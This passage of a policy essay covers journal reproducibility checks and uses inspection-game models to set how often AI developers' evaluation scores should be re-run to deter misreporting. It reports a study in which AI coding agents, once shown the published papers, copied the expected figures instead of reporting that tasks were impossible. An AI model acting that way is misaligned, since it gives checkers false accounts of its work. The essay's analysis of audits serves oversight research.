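4. The data editor sends the author a report on any problems, and the author corrects them and resubmits.
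5. The editor gives the paper final acceptance.

If an author can't meet a requirement for reasons beyond their control, the editors may relax it and say so in the published article. The author still has to tell the data editor where the data came from.

The economist Seibold went through this process in 2020. He received conditional acceptance in June, submitted his files in August, heard in October that some required elements were missing, and received final acceptance in December. Because his data were confidential, he had to spend a week at the German State Pension Fund to rerun all the code, and the AEA's team could do only a "manual" check. While preparing the files, he found a small error in his results.

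The AEA Data Editor's *Impacts of AEA data editing* reports that Vilhuber's team has so far handled 2,791 manuscripts and written 4,470 reports, or 1.6 per manuscript. The team now checks about 400 articles a year. Undergraduates do almost all the checks, after about 20 hours of training. The AEA pays them, and Cornell supplies the computing time. Vilhuber expects the AEA to cut his budget.

### Outside verifiers at a political science journal

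The *American Journal of Political Science* (AJPS) has outsiders check results to keep the process objective. The Odum Institute at the University of North Carolina started doing this in 2015, and the Cornell Center for Social Sciences does it now. In its *Guidelines for Accepted Articles*, AJPS asks authors to re-run their own code before they submit the final draft, on a different computer if possible. The verifier then runs it again, and AJPS publishes the article only if this succeeds. Authors with restricted data can ask for an exemption from sharing the data, but must still provide the code.

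*Should Journals Be Responsible for Reproducibility?*, an Inside Higher Ed article by the journal's editor at the time and two colleagues, describes the first 95 verified papers, with figures up to May 2017. Verifying a paper took eight hours of work on average and added a median of 53 days to publication. Authors had to resubmit their files 1.7 times on average, usually because something was missing, the documentation was thin or a few numbers differed slightly. Almost all could fix the problems without major changes to the paper. Only one paper was at risk of losing its acceptance because of a failed check, which was still unresolved at the time.

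These checks found few serious flaws in the research. The editor and his colleagues thought that most of the problems the checks did find would have gone unnoticed if the journal had only confirmed that the required files were there.

### What researchers found when they re-ran published papers

Fišar and colleagues report that Chang and Li reproduced 22 (33%) of the 67 macroeconomics papers they tested, all published in leading journals between 2008 and 2013. Gertler and colleagues excluded papers with restricted data and still reproduced only 37% of 203 papers from 2016. Authors had supplied code for 72% of these papers, but it ran without errors in only 40% of attempts.

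The business journal *Management Science* began requiring disclosure in 2019. Its staff check that the files are complete and try to run the code, but they don't compare the output with the article. Fišar and colleagues recruited more than 700 volunteers to make that comparison after publication. The volunteers assessed 459 articles using only the files provided, without contacting the authors. In the table, an article counts as reproduced if any differences were too minor to affect its conclusions.

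| Articles reproduced | Before the 2019 rule | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Of all articles | 22 of 332 (7%) | 283 of 419 (68%) |
| Of those with files to check | 22 of 40 (55%) | 283 of 419 (68%) |
| Of those where the volunteer also had the data and software needed | 22 of 29 (76%) | 283 of 297 (95%) |

The rule mainly increased the share of authors who provided files for checking. When disclosure was voluntary, only about one in eight did. The rise from 76% to 95% is weaker evidence that the rule also improved the quality of the files, because few authors had volunteered them before and research habits may have been changing anyway.

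Under the rule, volunteers failed to reproduce 136 articles. For 88% of these they couldn't get all the data, for example because the data belonged to a company or came from a subscription service. Missing code affected 13%, poor documentation 7% and errors that the volunteers couldn't fix 5%. Some articles had more than one problem. Different results were a main reason for failure in only 4%, or about six articles, so most failures weren't evidence that the published result was wrong.

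A failure to reproduce a result can also be the checker's fault. Two volunteers separately assessed 294 of the articles and disagreed 14% of the time about whether an article was at least largely reproducible.

Political science shows a similar improvement. In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) used an AI-assisted system to re-run 384 papers from three leading journals. They estimate that 29.6% of papers were fully reproducible before the journals adopted transparency rules in 2015 and 2016, and 79.8% were afterwards. When the data and code were available, the system fully reproduced 237 of 251 papers (94%).

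Xu and Yang credit the improvement mainly to journals that ran the code themselves or had someone else run it, rather than just requiring authors to deposit it. Their figures only partly support this. Of the 147 papers that were not fully reproducible, 133 had no files or restricted data, and a deposit rule can fix missing files without anyone running the code. The *Journal of Politics* required deposits from 2015 but began verifying results only around 2021, yet its reproducibility rate for the whole period was 81%. The rate at AJPS, which had outside verification throughout, was 84%, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

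The Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who re-run published studies, examined 110 economics and political science papers published in 2022 and 2023 in journals that require authors to share data and code. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur 2026) reports that 85% were computationally reproducible. The rest were missing data or code, or their code failed to run or gave inconsistent results. The share of papers in these journals with files attached had risen from 59% in 2014 to about 90%, and where a journal appointed a data editor, much of the improvement came within a year.

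These journals are among the strictest, and most teams chose which paper to check, so 85% is probably too high for the social sciences as a whole. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and Daley, 2026) covers a wider range of research. Saunders, in *Half the Building Is Still Standing*, puts that project's rate at 53.6% and suggests the gap may be partly due to the age of the papers.

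### Hours per paper and AI checkers

The *Management Science* volunteers took a median of four hours per report, and a mean of almost nine. Xu and Yang's system usually needed less than ten minutes for a paper with usable files, and up to about an hour for the most complicated ones. That speed could let journals check far more papers, but an AI checker can be misled by the answer it is supposed to verify.

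In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues gave two AI agents the data and code from 54 papers, with identifying details removed. Claude Code completed 93.4% of 221 tasks correctly and Codex 62.1%. Ten of the tasks were impossible because material was missing, and both agents recognised all ten. When the researchers also supplied the published papers, Claude Code's accuracy on the impossible tasks fell to 63% and Codex's to 90%. The agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that they couldn't produce it.

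Anyone using an AI agent to re-run a developer's evaluation should remove the scores from the system card before giving it to the agent. This takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing even though ten tasks is a small sample and newer models may do better.

Having people supervise the AI may not solve the problem. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (2026) reports that human checkers with AI help had no measurable advantage over those without it, and found fewer major errors. That experiment used general-purpose language models, which may be worse at this work than specialised coding agents.

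### Restricted data and certificates

Some journals can check results from data that is not public. AJPS encourages authors with an exemption to show the verifiers their data anyway. AJPS's *Verification, Verification* (2019) introduced a "Protected Access" badge for articles whose data is held in a protected repository. The verifiers have checked this data, but readers must apply to the repository to get it.

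In *Reproducibility Certification*, CASD, a secure data centre in France, describes a more formal arrangement that it offers with a non-profit agency called cascad. The author sends cascad the paper, the code and a list of the software and datasets. CASD then puts the code and the confidential data on a virtual machine, separate from the one used for the research. A cascad employee, accredited by the official committee on statistical secrecy, can use this machine only during the check. If the code produces the paper's tables and figures, the author receives a certificate to show to journals and readers.

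The check takes 15 to 30 days. cascad charges €500, and CASD adds €2,000 for the secure environment after a project's first certification. The service is still small, with just over 30 certifications since the pilot by CASD's count.

AI evaluations with private questions or hazardous transcripts could use a similar arrangement. A neutral host would hold the material, and an accredited checker would examine it there and report only a verdict. This would work best for checking records, because a new run would also require either a connection to the developer's model or a copy of its weights.

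When certificates are voluntary, authors who expect to fail can avoid applying, and readers can't tell them apart from authors who never thought of applying. An AI developer could likewise request certificates only for its safest results.

### Small numerical differences

Xu and Yang round each number from the code to as many decimal places as the paper gives, then require an exact match. If the code produces 0.2468, a reported 0.25 matches but 0.24 does not. A paper is "fully reproducible" if every estimate in its main regression tables matches, and "largely reproducible" if more than 80% do. Xu and Yang leave out standard errors, partly because some of them depend on random numbers.

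Such a strict rule makes sense only when the checker uses the author's code. Teams in Brodeur's project rewrote the analysis in different statistical software 23 times, and found minor differences in ten cases and major ones in three. Fišar and colleagues instead asked their volunteers to judge whether any differences changed the article's conclusions. This is closer to the auditor's idea of materiality, but it leaves more room for disagreement.

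### Checking everything first or some papers later

A check before publication catches errors before anyone relies on them, and authors who expect it have a reason to look for their own mistakes, as Seibold did. But most authors still aren't careful enough to pass at the first attempt, even when they know their work will be checked. At the *Quarterly Journal of Political Science*, which reviews authors' code, only 4 of 24 sets of files worked without modification, according to Fišar and colleagues. Some authors may leave the mistakes for the checker to find, since failing the first attempt only delays them and isn't made public.

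Later checks of selected papers can be much more thorough. The Institute for Replication's teams averaged 13 working days per paper, compared with eight hours at AJPS, and used the time to look for errors in the code and try other reasonable methods. The institute shows each report to the original authors, then publishes it with any response they make. About 95% of the authors it contacted replied, and some disagreement remained over 23% of the papers. AJPS has also created a channel for critical reanalyses by outsiders, which its editors announced in *New AJPS Correspondence and Corrections Policies* (Reiter and Berinsky, 2026).

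Public criticism is more embarrassing than a private request for corrections, but most authors have little reason to expect it. Xu and Yang predict that cheaper checks will make audits more likely and authors therefore more careful, though they did not measure this. *Management Science* did not compare any output before publication, yet 95% of its checkable articles were reproduced. This suggests that compulsory disclosure alone can achieve much of the benefit, at least when someone checks that the files are complete.

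Later checks also depend on someone keeping the files. When Xu and Yang returned to 67 older studies that one of them had already reproduced, the public files for 12 had disappeared. Later checks of AI evaluations face the same problem when the models have been retired.

### Applying the journals' methods to AI developers

Statistical code usually gives the same answer each time it runs on the same data, and a checker's mistake is unlikely to reproduce an author's exact numbers, so Fišar and colleagues could safely accept the better of two volunteers' verdicts. A model's answers vary between runs, so someone checking an AI evaluation who ran it twice and kept the score closer to the developer's would overstate the agreement.

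However, when a program grades an AI evaluation, the grading is as repeatable as a journal's tables. If the developer in the invented case hands over all 200 saved transcripts and a program grades them, the checker should get exactly 76 successes, and any other number needs an explanation. Regrading costs very little, so a checker could recalculate every program-graded result in a system card and save the expensive re-runs for a sample.

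Like any re-scoring, this does not verify the developer's transcripts. Journal checks have a similar limitation, because they usually start from data the author has already cleaned. Only about 30% of the papers in Brodeur's project came with the raw data and the code used to clean it. When Gertler and colleagues tried to start from the raw data, their success rate fell from 37% to 14%.

The larger obstacle is that an AI checker usually can't stop a developer from publishing a score or releasing a model. Authors accept months of delay and repeated corrections because they want the journal to publish their work. Without a similar incentive, AI developers might behave like *Management Science* authors before 2019, most of whom provided nothing. The editor's role could be filled by someone with similar power over developers, such as a regulator who can block a release or a large customer who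 requires a check in its contract.

Journals usually let authors correct their mistakes privately, which encourages cooperation. An organization checking AI evaluations could also let developers correct mistakes privately before they publish a system card, but it should publish a list of the corrections. Otherwise, a developer could submit an inflated score and withdraw it without consequence if the organization objected.

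A perfect match does not show that a study was sound. Brodeur's teams found that 85% of the papers were reproducible, but about a quarter of all the papers had coding errors. These included many duplicated observations and mislabelled main variables. When the teams made other reasonable choices in the analysis, only 72% of the statistically significant results stayed significant and in the same direction.

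More experienced teams tended to find results less robust, probably because they were better at spotting weaknesses. A student with 20 hours of training can confirm that the code produces the published table, but it takes someone who knows the subject to judge whether the table answers the research question. Similarly, a checker re-running a test of biological weapons knowledge would need a biologist to read the questions.

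## How often re-runs must happen to deter misreporting

Someone who re-runs only a few AI results will never check most of the false ones, so the re-runs also have to discourage developers from misreporting. Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. The field grew out of arms control problems in the 1960s, according to *Inspection Games*, a survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) that treats inspection as an extension of statistical testing. An ordinary test assesses whether chance could explain a gap between two figures, and an inspection game adds an opponent who decides whether to falsify a figure, knowing how the inspector is likely to test it.

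### The deterrence condition

A developer is deciding whether to misreport one result. It gains g if nobody finds out, and loses L if a re-run exposes it. The checker re-runs the result with probability p, and the re-run exposes the misreporting with probability d, its detection power. The chance of exposure is p × d, so misreporting brings an average payoff of

(1 − pd) × g − pd × L

Honest reporting brings zero. Misreporting therefore stops paying when

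pd ≥ g / (g + L)

If a developer would gain 1 from undetected misreporting and lose 9 if exposed, the chance of exposure has to be at least 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, to deter misreporting. If a re-run exposes misreporting half the time, the checker has to re-run at least 20% of results. The table gives the required rate for other cases.

| Loss compared with gain | d = 0.25 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
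| Half as large | Impossible | Impossible | 74% |
| Equal | Impossible | 100% | 56% |
| 4 times as large | 80% | 40% | 22% |
| 9 times as large | 40% | 20% | 11% |
| 99 times as large | 4% | 2% | 1% |

Even re-running every result would not deter the developer if d, the chance that a re-run detects misreporting, is smaller than g / (g + L), where g is the developer's gain from undetected misreporting and L is its loss if caught. Doubling d halves the share of results that must be re-run, so a checker with a fixed budget may do better with fewer, more thorough re-runs.

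False alarms raise the rate, because they make honesty less rewarding. Suppose a re-run wrongly condemns an honest result with probability f, and the developer loses L just the same. An honest developer now expects to lose p × f × L, and misreporting has to be at least that bad:

p ≥ g / (d(g + L) − fL)

With f = 5%, this is 1 / (0.5 × 10 − 0.05 × 9), or about 22%.

Requiring a larger gap before flagging a result reduces false alarms but raises the required re-run rate. If the noise follows a normal distribution and the checker tests in one direction, lowering the false-alarm rate f to 1% also lowers the detection rate d from 50% to about 25%, and the required re-run rate rises to 42%. Repeating suspicious tests works better because it can eliminate false alarms without missing as many real cases. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives audit policies against strategic opponents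 but leaves noisy or partial verification as an open problem, and re-runs are usually both noisy and partial.

### Committing to a rate

A checker also has a reason to save money. Suppose each re-run costs the checker 1, and each misreported result that nobody exposes costs the public 20. If every developer were honest, re-runs would waste money and the checker would stop. Developers would notice and start misreporting, which would make re-runs worthwhile again.

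The game behind this cycle has a mixed equilibrium, where both sides act at random and neither can do better by changing. The checker re-runs 20% of results, which leaves the developer indifferent between honesty and misreporting. The developer misreports with a probability q that leaves the checker indifferent about re-running. A re-run saves q × 0.5 × 20 on average and costs 1, and these are equal when q is 10%.

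The checker and the developer thus each act at a rate that depends on the other's payoffs. Raising L from 9 to 19 halves the re-run rate to 10%, but the developer still misreports 10% of the time. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which studies a similar game between an AI system that solves tasks and an auditor, identifies this as the "paradox of penalties". Researchers have debated whether the paradox holds in repeated games and games with more players. Halving the cost of re-runs would work better in this equilibrium, because it would halve the misreporting rate.

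The checker can avoid the problem by announcing a rate and sticking to it. If developers know that the checker will re-run 21% of results whatever happens, they do better by reporting honestly, and misreporting falls from 10% to zero with almost the same number of re-runs. The combined loss to the checker and the public falls from 2 per result to about 0.2. The mathematician Michael Maschler made this argument in 1966, and von Stengel proves it for a wider class of games in *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014).

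The promise to re-run evaluations has to be credible, because the checker has little reason to keep it when developers report honestly. After three years without a discrepancy, a funder might well cut the budget. Setting the money aside in advance would help, as would a public random draw, which von Stengel compares to a roulette wheel.

### A limited number of re-runs

Inspectors often have a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer period. Melvin Dresher analysed a game in which an inspector has m inspections for n periods. The other side sees each inspection and plans a single violation, and an inspection in the same period always catches it. Von Stengel gives the best chance of inspecting in the next period:

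chance of inspecting = s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m)

s(n, m) = bᵐ + C(n, 1) bᵐ⁻¹ + C(n, 2) bᵐ⁻² + … + C(n, m)

Here b is the penalty divided by the gain, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods from n. With only one inspection left, the chance is simply 1 / (n + b), except in the last period, when the inspector always uses it. For four model releases, one re-run and a penalty nine times the gain, this gives:

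| Release | Chance of a re-run, if still unused | Chance of a re-run overall |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1/13 | 7.7% |
| Second | 1/12 | 7.7% |
| Third | 1/11 | 7.7% |
| Fourth | Certain | 76.9% |

The checker usually saves the re-run for the end, because it deters misreporting only until it is used. But there is a 23% chance that the checker uses it earlier, after which the developer can misreport safely. Announcing the schedule solves only part of the problem. Von Stengel shows that the inspected party then complies while inspections remain and starts cheating once they run out.

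A fixed quota is therefore a poor design if developers can see it being used up. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead fix an overall frequency of inspection, using a public randomisation device. In this example, a separate chance of just over 10% of a re-run at each release would deter the developer every time. This would take about 0.4 re-runs on average, though the checker would need enough money for four.

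Another solution is to keep the re-run secret. A checker who uses an ordinary customer account may be able to re-run a test without the developer noticing. If the checker secretly chooses one of the four releases, each has a 25% chance of being re-run, well above the 10% needed to deter misreporting.

Von Stengel also extends Dresher's game to several violations with different gains. The best schedule doesn't depend on how many violations the other side plans, which a checker wouldn't know. This holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to the gain from it.

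### Unequal stakes, escalation and reputation

A false score is worth more to a developer on some tests than on others. With L = 9 and d = 0.5, the checker has to re-run a result with probability 62% if a false score is worth 4 to the developer, 20% if it is worth 1, and 4% if it is worth 0.2. If a system card has three results worth 4, four worth 1 and five worth 0.2, deterring misreporting on all twelve takes 2.9 re-runs on average. A uniform rate would have to be 62%, which means 7.4 re-runs on average. This supports concentrating re-runs on the results with the highest stakes while leaving every other result some chance of selection.

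The checker has to guess how much a company would gain from reporting a false score. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models audits of whether companies have made their AI systems forget data they had to remove. It assumes that the auditor knows a key characteristic of the model, for example from an official registry. No registry will list the gain from a false score, so a cautious checker should assume a high figure.

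A flat penalty also encourages a developer that has falsified one result to falsify more. Suppose it falsifies ten results, each worth 1 and each with an independent 10% chance of exposure. If the checker exposes any of them, the developer loses the gain from those results and incurs a single penalty of 9. On average, it gains 9 from the unexposed results and has a 65% chance of incurring the penalty, so its expected net gain is about 3.1.

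Escalation removes this advantage. If one failure leads the checker to re-examine the whole system card thoroughly enough to expose the other nine misreported results, the developer loses all ten gains plus a further 9, and ends up 2.4 worse off on average. Escalation can also cover later releases. If the developer faces full checks on its next nine models and loses 1 from the delay each check causes, L doubles to 18 and the ordinary re-run rate can fall from 20% to about 11%.

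Going back to old results gives the checker more chances to find a false one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates the effect of repeated audits for companies that handle personal data. If an auditor inspects 8 of 20 controls and spots a faulty one 80% of the time, each audit has a 32% chance of catching a given fault, and three annual audits have a 69% chance. A faulty control stays in place from year to year, but AI companies replace their models, so a checker can re-run the evaluation behind a two-year-old score only if the developer has archived the model.

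L includes lost reputation as well as fines. Customers may stop believing a company's other scores, and investors may wonder what else is wrong. Unlike a fixed fine, this loss grows with the size of the company. But it depends on the public hearing about the failure and believing it, so a checker who raises too many false alarms will reduce the loss for every company. A company that expects to run out of money unless its next model succeeds may care very little about its reputation in two years.

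### Road projects in Indonesia

Field experiments with other kinds of audit give some idea of how well the theory works. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. The government normally audited about 4% of such projects. Olken randomly chose some villages and told them, before construction began, that auditors would definitely come.

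To measure theft, Olken's engineers dug samples out of the finished roads, surveyed local prices and asked villagers about wages. They then compared each road's estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. The threat of an audit reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points, enough to make the audits cost-effective, according to the working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption*.

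Almost 20% of the money was still missing in villages that knew an audit was coming. The audit probability p was 100%, so either the detection power or the penalty must have been too low. Olken's evidence suggests both were. The auditors mostly found procedural faults that could not prove theft. Prosecutions were rare, although the auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting.

Officials in the audited villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives, so they may have replaced one form of corruption with another. AI developers could similarly respond to re-runs by falsifying fewer scores but leaving out more results. The experiment compared only audit rates of 4% and 100%, so it doesn't show what a rate of 20% would have achieved.

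### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a re-check rate of 20% in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential have to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. The average factory paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it would have cost to take the readings properly. When independent engineers repeated some of the measurements, they found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

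For two years, the researchers changed the rules for about half of 473 factories:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Engineers repeated a random 20% of each auditor's readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once, and they were more truthful where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come just from using better auditors. The factories also cut their pollution.

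These results are encouraging for a checker who can re-run only one result in five. But all four changes happened at once, so Duflo and colleagues cannot separate their effects. They argue that repeat measurements alone would have been a weak incentive, because an auditor who wanted the factory's business next year would still have gained from a reputation for leniency. The repeat measurements also tested the auditors' work, so they are more like a test of the checker than of an AI developer.

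### What the law adds to the loss

L has been an invented figure so far, but the legal penalties for a false safety claim give a rough idea of part of its real size.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is already in force. It prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. Catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with biological weapons, cyberattacks by an unsupervised model and loss of control, if they could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law also prohibits these developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

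In the invented case, falsely reporting 38% could break the rule on frameworks if the company's framework includes the promise of stricter security at 40%. A false mathematics score would probably not break either rule. The law also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

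New York made a similar cut, reducing the RAISE Act's maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Enforcement begins in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the act contains a similar ban on false statements about catastrophic risk.

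Illinois's SB 315 has the same maximum penalties as New York's law and also takes effect in January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that both states expressly bar private lawsuits under these laws, so a customer who relied on a false score could not sue under either one.

Fines in the EU can be far larger. The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists a maximum of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the relevant rules, gives misleading information in response to an official request, or refuses access to a model for an evaluation. A false score in a system card might not be enough by itself for a fine, but the Commission could ask for the evidence behind the score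 and could then fine the company for a false answer.

The table shows the largest gain that each maximum penalty would deter when d is 0.5. The EU figures are for a hypothetical company with $50 billion in turnover.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Gain deterred by re-running one result in five | Gain deterred by re-running every result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | $110,000 | $1 million |
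| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million in each state | $110,000 | $1 million |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million in each state | $330,000 | $3 million |
| EU | $1.5 billion | $170 million | $1.5 billion |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that every exposure leads to the maximum penalty. A re-run that scores 6 points higher than the system card is far from proving that the developer made a false statement in bad faith. The figures also assume that the developer loses its gain, but the developer may already have earned the money if the re-run comes months after the release. If it keeps the gain, the condition for deterrence becomes pd × L ≥ g, and re-running every result with a $1 million penalty deters gains of only up to $500,000.

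In the US, the Federal Trade Commission can also act against deceptive claims to consumers. These could include an inflated programming score, which state laws on catastrophic risk generally would not cover. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, so it more often obtains an order and can seek fines if the company breaks it.

### When no checking rate is enough

A false safety score could be worth much more than $1 million. Suppose a new model will bring in an extra $100 million a week, and an honest score of 42% would delay it by four weeks while the company tightens its security. Reporting 38% instead would gain the developer up to $400 million, while the maximum penalties for a first violation in all three states total $3 million. To deter this, the chance of exposure would have to be at least 400 / 403, or 99.3%, and a noisy re-run cannot detect a difference of only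 a few points that reliably.

A fine of $1.5 billion, the EU maximum, would lower the required chance of exposure to 21%. If a re-run had a 50% chance of detecting misreporting (d = 0.5), the checker would have to re-run 42% of such results. If the Commission imposed the maximum in only one case out of ten, the expected fine would be $150 million, and even re-running every such result would not be enough to deter misreporting at that detection power.

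Re-running one in five evaluations would be enough only if the company expected to lose at least $3.6 billion. That would be a huge fine, but it is only 0.36% of a $1 trillion company's value, so a small fall in the share price could deter misreporting more than all three state laws. It is hard to predict whether investors would react that strongly to one false score.

Reducing the gain from misreporting may be more practical than increasing the loss from being caught. If a regulator or a large customer refused to accept the model until the check was complete, the developer would gain much less time by misreporting. Intermediate thresholds would also help, because a company that had to add some protection at 30%, more at 35% and the rest at 40% would save less by understating its score by a few points.

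### Errors, omissions and lenient checkers

The game assumes that the developer knows its score is false. A team that overlooks a bug in its grader isn't weighing g against L, so the threat of a re-run can only encourage it to be more careful. That incentive is weak. If better internal checks would cut a company's error rate from 10% to 2%, and each error has a 10% chance of being exposed, with a loss of 9 if it is, the checks reduce the expected loss by only 0.08 × 0.1 × 9, or about 0.07 per result. The good-faith exemptions in California and Illinois weaken the incentive further, although they cover only reasonable errors. Re-runs can still find careless errors in the sample, which may be worth more than the deterrence.

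The game also treats the company as one person. A manager whose bonus depends on the launch date may get much of the benefit of a false score, and may have left by the time a re-run exposes it. Penalties on the company deter that manager only if the company watches its own staff.

A more serious objection is that frequent re-runs give developers more reason to leave a result out. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) analyses a similar problem, in which a model reports how much each factor influenced a decision, such as whom to hire. If an auditor checks factors in proportion to their reported importance, the model's best strategy is to report that no factor mattered. But if the model is rewarded for each factor it reports, it can gain by listing factors that had no effect. Similarly, rewarding AI developers for the number of results they publish could lead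 them to fill system cards with easy, irrelevant tests.

SB 53 offers a partial remedy for missing results. It requires large developers to summarise the results of the catastrophic-risk assessments they carry out under their own frameworks, so omitting a result could be a violation. It also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report violations to the Attorney General.

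The checker may not look very hard either. Illinois will require annual outside audits of large developers from January 2028. Under the engrossed bill published by the Illinois General Assembly, the developer hires and pays the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat. The bill forbids payment that depends on the audit's results, and neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. But an auditor who wants to be rehired the next year still has a reason to be lenient.

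In Gujarat, auditors could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row and could lose their licence for false reports, yet 29% of the readings the engineers checked were false passes. In the game, a lenient checker has a low d, the chance that a re-run exposes misreporting. If a developer gains 1 from undetected misreporting and loses 9 when exposed, a checker with a d below 10% cannot deter misreporting even by re-running every evaluation.

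The Illinois audits may do little to test published scores. They examine whether the company follows its safety framework, and the bill does not list re-running tests among the required contents of the audit report. The law does require developers to publish their summaries in a machine-readable form, which should make claims easier to verify, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

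A regulator that wanted re-runs to deter misreporting could copy more of the Gujarat experiment. It could assign checkers to developers at random and pay them from a fund that all the developers contribute to. A second body could then repeat one in five of each checker's re-runs, which would add roughly 20% to the cost.
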